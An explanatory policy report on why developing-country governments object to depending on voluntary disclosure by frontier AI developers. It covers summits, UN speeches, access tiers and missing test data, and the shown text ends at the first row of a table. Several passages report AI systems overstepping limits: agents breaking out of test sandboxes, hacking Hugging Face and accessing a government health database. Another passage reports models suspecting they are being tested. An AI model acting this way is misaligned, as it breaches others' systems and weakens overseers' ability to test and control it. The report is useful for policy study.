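# Developing governments' complaints about opaque frontier AI development, and the limits of voluntary disclosure

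## Frontier AI and who is told about it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, train these models. Most governments buy the models, regulate them or own networks that attackers may use them against, but know little about how the companies built and tested them. Much of what governments do know comes from voluntary disclosure, which is information that developers release without being legally required to. Governments of poorer and smaller countries object to depending on voluntary disclosure.

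In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a working definition of frontier AI at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, defines frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". General-purpose models can handle many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and operating a computer. The definition has no fixed threshold. A model at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it in late 2026, so a rule or contract that names particular models goes out of date quickly.

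Few organisations can afford to develop frontier AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. The first phase of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, reports that the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025 and China 35, and that companies rather than universities or governments made over 90% of the world total. "Notable" is a broader category than "frontier", so the group of frontier developers is smaller still. Outsiders now know least about the most capable models. The same chapter reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, model size, dataset size or training time for several of their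 largest systems.

### Where the information comes from

Facts about a model emerge at different stages, and the developer usually learns them first. During training, the developer gathers and filters data, runs the long first phase that gives the model its general abilities, and then refines the model's behaviour with further examples and rewards. By the end it knows what data it kept and removed, how much computing power it used, and which behaviour it rewarded. Outsiders can estimate the computing power independently, but they have no comparable way to reconstruct the dataset.

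AI companies often use a model internally before releasing it to customers. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, focus on models that do privileged work inside the company: writing its code, generating training data and evaluating other models. Outsiders probably see less of this stage than any other, because internal use leaves no public traces such as a product page, a price or user complaints. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the resulting problem for regulators, who need facts about a system to show that the law covers it but cannot demand those facts until they have shown that it does. California's SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send the state confidential quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their own internal use. However,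 Charnock and colleagues point out that the law does not spell out what developers must reveal about the deployments themselves.

Testing overlaps with internal use and continues up to release, sometimes with outside testers. The model a tester sees may not be the one customers get. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz's account of Anthropic's November release, reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, received an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released one. A METR report from the same weeks on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research concerned another model, which Anthropic was using internally.

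At release, the developer decides who may use the model, at what price and with which safeguards. It usually also publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests, known risks and safeguards. The model then goes into operation, and the developer learns how people use and misuse it and what goes wrong. This stage has no end date, so the need for information about it is ongoing.

### Disclosure, access and evaluation

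Governments that ask for "transparency" may be asking for disclosure, access or evaluation. Disclosure is information that a developer gives out, publicly or in confidence. Access is permission to use a model. Evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Anthropic's November 2026 release shows how much the three differ.

Anthropic published test results with Mythos 5.2. One set covered more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from outside systems. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for Mythos 5. This disclosure is useful, but readers have to rely on the company's own account of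 what it measured and found.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model, offered with different levels of access. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, for $8 per million input tokens (a token is a fragment of text) and $40 per million output tokens. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A finance ministry that buys Fable can test whether the model reads its budget documents correctly, which it could not learn from any published report. But Fable blocks requests for penetration testing, and Anthropic answers them with a weaker model, so the ministry cannot find out what the model would do to the ministry's own network without the safeguards.

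To learn that, the ministry would need an evaluation, which requires more than access to the public product. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the OpenAI model broke in on all 12 attempts. The institute had a version without the public product's guardrails against cyberattacks. A median run cost $168 in tokens, which almost any government could afford. The five months of expert work and OpenAI's agreement to supply the unguarded model would be harder to match.

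Evaluation also has limits. The institute stressed that its results are a lower bound on what the models can do. Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than its other recent models that they suspected a test, which makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use. A government with all three kinds of information would still be uncertain, but it would have some way to check a developer's account.

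### The three audiences

Frontier AI developers tell their home government first. For Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, that is the US government, and The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* lists all five as having testing agreements with it. The agreements run through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department. In May 2026, CAISI reported more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and it can run tests in classified settings.

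President Trump added a second arrangement in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It provides for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government certain models for up to 30 days before any "trusted partners" receive them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The White House finalised the framework in August but, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), had still not published it on September 10. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu points out that nobody has published criteria for becoming a trusted partner either. Outsiders, including foreign governments, therefore cannot judge whether they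 could qualify.

The second audience is allied governments with AI safety institutes. This group roughly took shape in May 2024, when ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on testing science in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The ten were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. National institutes now cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which also includes Kenya, so the division between allies and other countries is not entirely clear.

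Britain has the best access of these allies, but in autumn 2026 that access depended on decisions by American companies and the US government. Its institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but on September 1 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving the institute access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter to Parliament from the institute's head, Henry de Zoete, who wrote that by Anthropic's account no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. Later that month the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. By October 11 the administration had reportedly reversed its position, according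 to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). In November the institute was among the outside testers of the model behind Fable and Mythos 5.2 before its release.

Allied governments do have access, but a third party can end it. The American framework is formally voluntary, yet a request from Washington was apparently enough to put Britain's access in doubt. Allies with smaller institutes and less diplomatic weight presumably have less assurance of keeping theirs.

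The third audience is everyone else, including nearly all developing governments. They typically receive the published documents, the product as the developer sells it, and any results that testers elsewhere choose to release. Sixteen companies pledged to follow a similar ranking in the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised public transparency except where it would raise risks or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit, and reserved the fuller detail for "trusted actors, including their respective home governments". A government that hosts no frontier developer could still count as a trusted actor, but it has no obvious claim to that detail.

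Publication still helps the third audience. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that shared visibility builds trust and lets more people act in the public interest. When the UK institute published its hacking results, any ministry in the world could read them. On their release, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told British organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Ministries elsewhere had to work out for themselves what the results meant for their own systems, without access to the model version that produced them. They cannot count on even ordinary use of the latest models. Business Standard reported that the US government had blocked Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

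### Which governments count as developing

"Developing government" here means the government of a low- or middle-income country or of a small island developing state. The World Bank classifies countries by national income per person, and the United Nations keeps the list of small island states. The definition includes island states because an income test alone would group countries like Barbados with Germany. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, but the World Bank classes it as high-income. Singapore is also on the UN list, but it is grouped here with the allies.

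Developing countries differ in how much leverage their governments have over AI developers. India has about 1.4 billion people and Brazil more than 200 million, so a developer that wants to sell in either market has a commercial reason to answer its regulators' questions. Rwanda, with around 14 million people, offers a much smaller market, and Barbados almost none. Bengio and colleagues estimate that adoption probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, while in some countries more than half the population uses AI. Countries with few users are still exposed, because an attacker can use a frontier model against their networks.

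These governments also differ in diplomatic presence. Brazil, India and Rwanda attended the Bletchley summit, but Barbados did not. Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were among those with nominees on the advisory panel for the report by Bengio and colleagues. That gave them a voice in a serious scientific assessment, but the assessment relied on published evidence.

### The summits, 2023 to 2026

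Four summits have dealt with frontier AI at the level of heads of government and ministers. On disclosure, they stood as follows.

- November 2023, Bletchley Park. Governments encouraged developers to offer "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about their plans to measure and reduce harmful capabilities. They did not settle what developers should reveal, to whom or by when.
- May 2024, Seoul. The 16 companies made their pledge, with its exceptions and its fuller tier for trusted actors. They would also take input from home governments on where to set their risk thresholds, according to the UK government. Separately, 27 countries and the EU undertook to promote credible outside evaluations, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed that statement. Brazil and China, both present at Bletchley, did not.
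- February 2025, Paris. Signatories noted the earlier voluntary commitments and promised to "continue the work on AI transparency", in the text that the Canadian Prime Minister's Office (2025) released. They added no duty to disclose anything. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.
- February 2026, New Delhi. The declaration won the backing of 88 countries and international organisations, this time including the United States, the United Kingdom and China. Its main concerns were the cost of computing power, internet access and training. Hindustan Times' *AI Summit in India concludes with 86 countries signing New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes a text without legal force and seven voluntary frameworks beside it, one of them a shared stock of testing tools and benchmarks. Companies made pledges of their own in New Delhi, and calls for firmer international rules came during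 2026 from New York, Paris and Bridgetown.

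## What developing governments object to

Most delegations talked about AI at the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026. Khalilur Rahman, the Assembly's president, said as he closed the debate on 28 September that 128 delegations had raised it, compared with five four years earlier, as Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reported. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) gives the total as 194 statements. A separate tracker found mentions by 122 countries, according to News' *60% of leaders mention AI at UN General Assembly speech* (2026), and the Assembly's spokesperson gave a preliminary share of more than 60%, which fits either count. The two counts probably used different rules for whom to include and what counts as a mention. Rahman's figure is safer to cite because it covers the finished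 debate. His claim that AI came up more often than climate change is doubtful, because the spokesperson said that nearly three-quarters of speakers had raised climate.

The 128 include rich countries and speakers who mostly praised AI, so the number does not measure how many governments are unhappy with AI developers. The complaints come from a smaller group of officials. They object that they must trust systems they cannot check, hear about risks late, have no part in setting standards, and have no recourse when harmed.

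### Systems they cannot check

Rwanda's prime minister, Justin Nsengiyumva, made the most developed case, at a discussion of AI governance during the Assembly. As KT Press reported it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Populations and conditions differ between countries, so those that do not build frontier models "should not simply trust" that foreign systems will work safely for them.
2. Before a government puts a powerful system to work, it needs to know whether the system is safe and reliable, and who is accountable if it fails.
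3. Most states "cannot assess a frontier model today", and that will remain true for years.
4. Including those states in talks on AI safety, without the capacity to test, is therefore "ceremonial".

The first step is well supported for everyday uses of AI. In July 2026, governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum open to every country, where members of the UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI presented their preliminary report. According to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the session, panel member Balaraman Ravindran said that missing data and thin local knowledge make it very hard to predict how models will perform or fail in the Global South. Another member, Anna Korhonen, said that current AI reflects only a handful of the world's 7,000 or more languages. A hospital in Kigali that wants an assistant in Kinyarwanda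 should not rely on results from English-speaking patients. Researchers have gathered so little evidence in such places that it is mostly unknown how much worse the assistant would do.

The case for local testing is much weaker for dangerous capabilities. If a model can find and exploit a flaw in widely used software, it can do so regardless of where it was tested. The British institute's hacking result for GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore as relevant to Rwanda as to Britain, although it cannot show which Rwandan networks could be breached. Safeguards probably fall in between, since a model that refuses a request in English may comply in another language. So Rwanda needs local tests for its hospitals and schools, but for hacking or weapons risks it mainly needs other people's results and some reason to believe them.

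The second step is hard to dispute as a principle of public purchasing, but it combines two needs. A government needs to know whether a system is reliable, which test results can show. It also needs to settle who is responsible if the system fails, and only a law or a contract can do that.

The third step is right about the hardest tests, since few governments could build anything like the British institute's simulated company network. But a ministry that can buy a model can also try it on its own documents, so "cannot assess" is too strong for ordinary uses. The years-long wait that Nsengiyumva forecast also depends on how far countries pool their efforts, and he offered Rwanda's National AI Agency as a regional host for shared testing. Even with more trained testers, governments would still need a developer's permission to examine a model without its safeguards.

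Countries much richer than Rwanda also have this problem. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, told the Assembly on 22 September that countries must build the capacity to audit models instead of depending on a few private actors, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported.

Some of what happened in Geneva fits the conclusion that inclusion without capacity is ceremonial. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries. Most governments had three minutes each to speak, after which the microphones switched off automatically. The UN transcript breaks off partway through the statement by the Republic of Congo's foreign minister, with a note that the speaker was interrupted. Earlier in the year the G77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, had asked the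 organisers to keep avoiding simultaneous sessions because many of its delegations were too small to cover them.

However, a seat can matter even to a government that cannot test models. El Salvador co-chaired the Dialogue, and Costa Rica, with Spain, led the negotiations that created both the Dialogue and the scientific panel. In climate negotiations, small island states helped get the 1.5°C goal into the Paris Agreement without having leading climate laboratories, but they could draw on a large body of published science. Much less has been published about frontier AI. A more defensible version of Nsengiyumva's conclusion is that inclusion is ceremonial for a government that can neither test a model nor see credible results from someone who has.

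Few officials have asked for such results directly. The clearest request came in Geneva from Eunice Luambia, Zambia's permanent representative, who spoke for a group of countries that promotes cooperation on AI skills and infrastructure. She called for transparent models and algorithms, and for countries to share risk assessment tools and safety testing data. She did not say which data developers should hand over, or to whom.

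### Hearing of risks late

Officials have said much less about this. In Geneva, Cambodia's telecommunications minister, Chea Vandeth, asked for an active exchange of information on emerging AI capabilities and products, and for cooperation on monitoring incidents so that lessons from one country could benefit the rest. He was asking governments to help each other, and did not accuse any company of withholding a warning. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, warned that poorly governed AI could "expose critical systems", according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). He was talking about the danger, and only by implication about who hears of it first.

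Developing governments could cite two incidents made public during the same UN week. As the Assembly opened, the UN's scientific panel published an account of OpenAI agents that had broken out of their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The Security Council met on frontier AI that day, and some of the plainest calls for notice came from company executives. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked for stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for international mechanisms to report serious incidents, according to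 Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

A lack of complaints about late warnings does not show that developing governments don't mind them. A government can complain about a delay only after it learns of the risk and finds out that someone else knew earlier, and governments that don't receive early notice are the least likely to find out.

### Standards written by others

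Officials are much more outspoken about their lack of influence. Nsengiyumva described a global conversation held in two rooms, one where AI companies discuss safety among themselves and another where rival governments negotiate. The countries that will use the technology and bear the consequences of its failures are in neither room. He supported slowing frontier development but objected to how the decision was being made, saying the world had never agreed to "a pace set by a handful of companies and countries".

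Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, made a similar complaint at the Security Council on 23 September. The Straits Times quoted her as saying that developing countries should not become "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" or simply receive standards they had too little part in shaping. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, had told the Assembly the day before that a handful of technology companies were promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries". He accused them of bypassing the UN and its scientific panel.

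These officials want a say for different reasons, which affect what they need to know. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects several of these reasons. Mia Mottley, prime minister of Barbados, argued on 24 September that every state should have the chance to shape the rules because AI will affect every state. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, tied Africa's claim to the critical minerals the continent supplies. The Congolese prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, also linked AI infrastructure to minerals, including cobalt. Neither the argument about AI's reach nor the one about minerals depends on information that developers keep secret, since Mottley needs to show only that AI affects Barbados and a mining country can count its own exports.

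A third argument is about data, and secrecy does make this one harder to pursue. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) warns of dependence on foreign systems, including some that companies trained on developing countries' own national data. Mohamed Menfi, president of Libya's Presidential Council, also objected in Geneva to others exploiting African data without benefit to Africans. To press that claim against a particular company, a government would have to show that its data went into the model. It usually cannot, because developers do not publish their full training datasets.

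Developing countries that complain about a lack of influence do have seats in the UN bodies, and the scientific panel draws its members from every region. But the standards that bind developers in practice mostly come from elsewhere. Under the Seoul pledges of 2024, companies promised to take input on their risk thresholds from their home governments, and most developing countries are not home to any of these companies. The United States also opposes the UN taking over this work. President Trump told the Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

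OpenAI's Sam Altman was closer to the developing countries on this point than the US government was. He told the same meeting that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", but he did not offer those countries a vote on them.

### Harm without recourse

Eswatini's prime minister, Russell Dlamini, addressed accountability most directly, in Geneva on 6 July. According to the United Nations transcript, he called voluntary principles important but "not enough". He wanted auditable rules, remedies that people can use, and clear responsibility when something goes wrong. Lesotho's deputy prime minister, Nthomeng Majara, asked for redress wherever AI affects fundamental rights or public services. Kenya's information minister, William Kabogo Gitau, objected more generally that countries of the Global South would bear "risks and harms they did not create". Luambia's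 group also wanted developers to obey the national law of any country where people use their products.

Mottley has made her own demands about liability and an off switch. Civil society groups have used harsher language than most ministers. The Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) says the emerging AI order grants "unbridled impunity to powerful corporations".

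Dlamini and Majara did not cite a case in which a developer had harmed their citizens and escaped responsibility. Their complaint is mostly about the future, which makes it harder to judge how large the problem is. It is still reasonable to want remedies in place before hospitals and welfare offices depend on these systems.

Secrecy is only one of the obstacles to legal recourse against a developer. Someone who sues for negligence normally has to show what the developer knew and what it failed to test, and the developer holds most of that evidence. A law could remove much of the need for this evidence by making the developer liable for certain harms regardless of fault. The claimant would still have to prove that the system caused the harm, and a small country would still have to enforce a judgment against a company with no assets there.

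### Secrecy, access, cost and influence

Officials often voice all of these grievances in one speech, so their concern about disclosure in particular is easy to overstate. For example, Uruguay delivered the *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) in New York on 8 May, during preparations for the Dialogue. The bloc expressed concern about "lack of transparency" in a sentence that also covered algorithmic bias and surveillance, and called voluntary approaches alone "insufficient to address systemic risks". Most of the rest of the statement dealt with computing power, data, finance, skills, technology transfer and a stronger voice in setting standards.

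The emphasis was even clearer in July, when G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) to the Dialogue itself described AI as "first and foremost, a development issue". The bloc's four priorities for the period ahead were building capacity, financing it, turning the Dialogue's talk into practical cooperation, and improving coordination within the UN. The bloc called transparency essential but did not ask frontier developers to publish anything specific, perhaps partly because China is associated with it. The May text complains that control over AI lies with a few countries and corporations "mainly from the North", a description that leaves out the frontier developers in China.

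The complaints about cost concern large gaps that would remain even if OpenAI and Anthropic published all their test results. Menfi said in Geneva that Africa has fewer than 2% of the world's data centres. Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes, said that Latin America and the Caribbean had attracted just 1% of global investment in AI.

Access can also improve without disclosure. The eleven BRICS countries, which include Brazil, China, Ethiopia, India, Indonesia and South Africa, held their summit in New Delhi in September 2026. Xi Jinping promised there to help set up a BRICS open-source AI community, according to The Irish Times' *West fears AI may kill us all*. The newspaper notes that Chinese models are more precisely open-weight, because anyone can download and adapt them but not see the training data. A government that accepts the offer gets a model it can run and examine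 on its own machines. That is very useful, but the government may know no more about how the company trained the model than Anthropic's customers know about how Anthropic trains its models.

Conversely, a company could publish excellent safety reports about a model that nobody in Dhaka can afford or is allowed to use. On 24 September, Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman (not the Assembly's president), asked the Assembly for technology transfer, skills and affordable access, none of which safety reports would provide.

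Some technical and institutional capacity helps with several complaints at once. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy for technology, said that African countries need enough of it to make meaningful choices about the AI in use on the continent, but need not each build a frontier model. People with those skills could read a system card critically, negotiate a contract and run local tests, though they would still need developers to disclose useful information.

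### Faster access, and the fear of being locked out

Many developing governments want AI sooner more than they want it better supervised. The BRICS declaration, which Indonesia's government joined, is a fair example. In the passage quoted by The Irish Times, the leaders recognised an "immense opportunity" for growth and development. They called for wider access to AI resources "while ensuring its safety, security, inclusiveness and reliability", and listed access first and mitigating risks last. The passage contains no request that developers disclose anything. South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, went further in his speech to the summit, backing external checks and government oversight of AI companies. He also said that countries should neither fear AI nor approach it recklessly.

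Nigeria was blunter at the General Assembly on 24 September, when Vice President Kashim Shettima, delivering President Bola Tinubu's statement, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." As Jahangir and Hendrix record, he accepted that people could use AI to wage war, but gave equal weight to its uses in healthcare, education and farming. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, rejected the premise of regulation altogether and promised not to regulate preemptively.

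India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, instead defended each nation's right to develop its own models and deployment strategies. He also urged countries of the Global South to ensure their concerns "do not get deprioritised", according to Outlook India, and proposed sharing home-grown tools with them. India is large enough to treat building its own models as a serious alternative to relying on foreign companies, while a country as small as Belize depends on others to share theirs.

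Pakistan has been the most explicit about the risk that safety rules could shut poorer countries out. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council on 23 September that he took calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Calls for control were increasing that week, including one from Finland and Norway. Pakistan's ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, returned to the point at the Council on 24 November, warning against security measures that become tools for blocking other countries' access to technology, according to the Turkish-language report *Pakistan BM Daimi Temsilcisi Shah, nükleer komutada yapay zeka kullanımına karşı çıktı*. In the same speech, he called for developing countries to take part in the "democratic, inclusive and equitable development" of such technologies, according to News' *Nuclear weapons must remain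 under human control* (2026).

This fear has a real basis, because Washington earlier blocked foreign access to Anthropic's latest models. When Amodei called in September for a slower pace, he added that any global decision should protect "the lead of the US and its allies". The government of Pakistan or Nigeria could reasonably read that as a plan in which its country stays behind.

The fear also complicates the demand for disclosure. If a developer reports that its new model is very good at breaking into networks, developing governments get a warning they badly need. But the same report also gives the developer's home government a reason to keep the model away from foreigners, including the officials in developing countries who would have to defend their networks.

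## What information they lack

Zambia's request in Geneva for safety testing data could have meant anything from a table of scores to the full record of every test. A government can make such a request precise by starting from a decision it has to make and asking which facts could change it. By that standard, governments lack information about unreleased models, training data, test results, safeguards, how AI is used in their country, and who is responsible when it fails. Frontier developers hold most of this information, but a government could find out for itself how its own staff use AI and could settle responsibility in a contract.

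### Unreleased models

Knowing what the best models can already do, including those that only their developers can use, would help a national cybersecurity agency decide how quickly to replace old systems. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gave outsiders an unusual amount of this information. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company described an internal model, Model 2, that appeared to be stronger than Mythos 5, its best product at the time. Staff used Model 2 "heavily" for coding, generating data and multi-step tasks that it carried out on its own, but Anthropic had no plans to release it.

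The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Model 2 scored roughly 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's own capability index, with wide error bars. Anthropic had not run its full set of pre-release tests on Model 2. An agency in Nairobi can't tell from that score difference whether Model 2 could break into the software that Kenyan ministries use.

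Public information about frontier models also goes out of date quickly. According to Mowshowitz, by November Anthropic was using a "Model 4" internally, while the Mythos 5.2 it sold was a variant of Model 3. METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, referred to Model 4. Mowshowitz considers the two models reasonably close in capability, so customers were probably not far behind in this case, but outsiders have no assurance that the next gap will be as small.

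A few invited reviewers see more. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, lists the unpublished evidence that the company shared. This evidence included an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for signs of faster AI research, and the questions from a staff survey on model use. METR also read five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version. Governments can read METR's conclusions but cannot check the unpublished evidence behind them.

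### Training data and its languages

Almost nothing about the training data of the leading closed models is public. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed. Mowshowitz found no meaningful change in the training section of the 5.2 system card. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* shows that a few languages dominate AI training data, but this general finding does not give the share of Kinyarwanda or Khmer in any particular product's training data.

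This gap matters less when a government is deciding whether to buy a model. A ministry that wants to know whether a model understands Kinyarwanda can ask it questions in Kinyarwanda, and the answers are better evidence than a count of Kinyarwanda pages in the dataset. The count would be more useful to a government deciding whether to pay for new local-language data, since it would show how much the developer already had. It would also help a government seeking compensation for the use of national data.

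Training data also affects how reliable published scores are, because a model that has seen the test questions in training will score higher than its ability warrants. Anthropic had an instance of Mythos 5 review a draft of the August risk report, with access to internal documents and messages. According to The Next Web, one of the model's criticisms was that some evaluations had leaked into the training data after a mechanism for keeping them out repeatedly failed. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. A health or education ministry comparing two products on their benchmark scores would have little chance of detecting such a leak itself.

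### Test methods and full results

Developers publish more about their tests than about their data, but often leave out what a reader needs to interpret the results. In one exercise for the 5.2 system card, teams used Mythos 5.2 on a scenario involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Thirteen of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. However, no submission has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

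Anthropic concluded that the model was still below its second threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what higher number would have crossed it. A government deciding how much to spend on disease surveillance therefore learns that the newer model helps more than the older one, but not how close the newer model is to the level at which Anthropic would act.

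Thresholds can also change between reports. One Anthropic threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build novel weapons. By August, The Next Web reported, it covered only AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said its models might give such people significant help and still fall short of the new threshold. An official who reads only that a model is below the threshold could easily think it is safer than the report shows.

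Developers also remove text from the reports they publish. In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it redacted text that might make misuse easier or might reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. Preventing misuse is a good reason to withhold details about weapons, but a foreign government has no way to judge whether Anthropic applied that reason well. An internal review team and Anthropic's technical employees could read the full version, and the company planned to show it to some outsiders. In its February risk report, Anthropic removed even the title of one appendix.

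### Safeguards that change or fail

A government that builds a public service on a frontier model needs to know which requests the safeguards will block and when that will change. Anthropic changed Fable's safeguards twice in the five months after its launch in June 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions with the September update. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks in early testing of the November version than with September's. Both changes probably help clinics, but the percentages do not show how often the model still blocks legitimate questions, because they leave out the original rate.

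OpenAI gave customers a similar warning about GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported that the model's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow, pause or stop a user's task. Such a delay may only annoy a programmer, but it could be serious for a nurse with a patient waiting.

Published descriptions of safeguards can also go out of date within days. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 came out on June 9 and had a list of corrections by June 11. One correction concerned the safeguards on using the model to develop other frontier models, which the first edition had described in their initial form.

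Sometimes the developer itself does not know that a safeguard is off. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. According to The Next Web's account of the August risk report, these filters did not run on traffic from the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off logging, so the problem was hard to find.

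Anthropic later searched the transcripts with another model and read the 62 flagged transcripts it could not attribute to its own teams or to deliberate testing. It found no clearly concerning misuse, but raised its February estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low". Even a government with a full copy of Anthropic's risk report would therefore have received the wrong rating in February, because the company had not considered these platforms as a source of risk.

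### Use inside the country, and responsibility for failure

Developers know a good deal about how customers use their models. OpenAI, for example, says it monitors for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that its users or developers did not intend, whenever outside customers have Astra use software tools. Governments mostly see broad estimates, such as the World Bank's report that ChatGPT took less than six months to get half of its traffic from middle-income countries.

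A figure like that does not help a health minister decide whether to issue rules for nurses who may already be pasting patient notes into a chatbot. A staff survey would help, and the minister can run one without a developer's permission. The World Bank finds that government guidelines and licences for generative AI are rare in low- and lower-middle-income economies, so many officials who use these tools probably use personal accounts and have no instructions.

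A survey will not reveal hostile use of AI. The World Bank describes how hackers used Claude against Mexican government agencies in December 2025 and took 150 gigabytes of data. When attackers work through a developer's service, its records may show which agencies they targeted and what they tried. Those details would help the victims decide which systems to repair first.

Before a ministry signs a contract for an AI system, it needs to know who would be responsible for the system's mistakes. Often this is undecided rather than secret. If a triage assistant sends a seriously ill child home, the developer, the company that built the application, the ministry and the nurse might share the blame, and the law may not yet specify in what proportion.

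### A constructed example: clinic triage in Kinyarwanda

Suppose that Rwanda's health ministry is considering an existing model, Claude Fable 5.2, for rural clinics. A nurse would type a patient's symptoms in Kinyarwanda, and the model would suggest whether to refer the patient at once, treat them that day or send them home with advice. The table lists nine questions the ministry would probably ask and marks whether each can be answered from the Fable 5.2 system card and Anthropic's accompanying announcement. The marks are based on the announcement, Help Net Security's and Mowshowitz's accounts of the release, and coverage of earlier versions.

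| The ministry's question | Mark | What it would learn |
|---|---|---|
| What will each consultation cost? | Answered | At $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a consultation with 2,000 tokens in and 500 out costs about 3.6 cents. |
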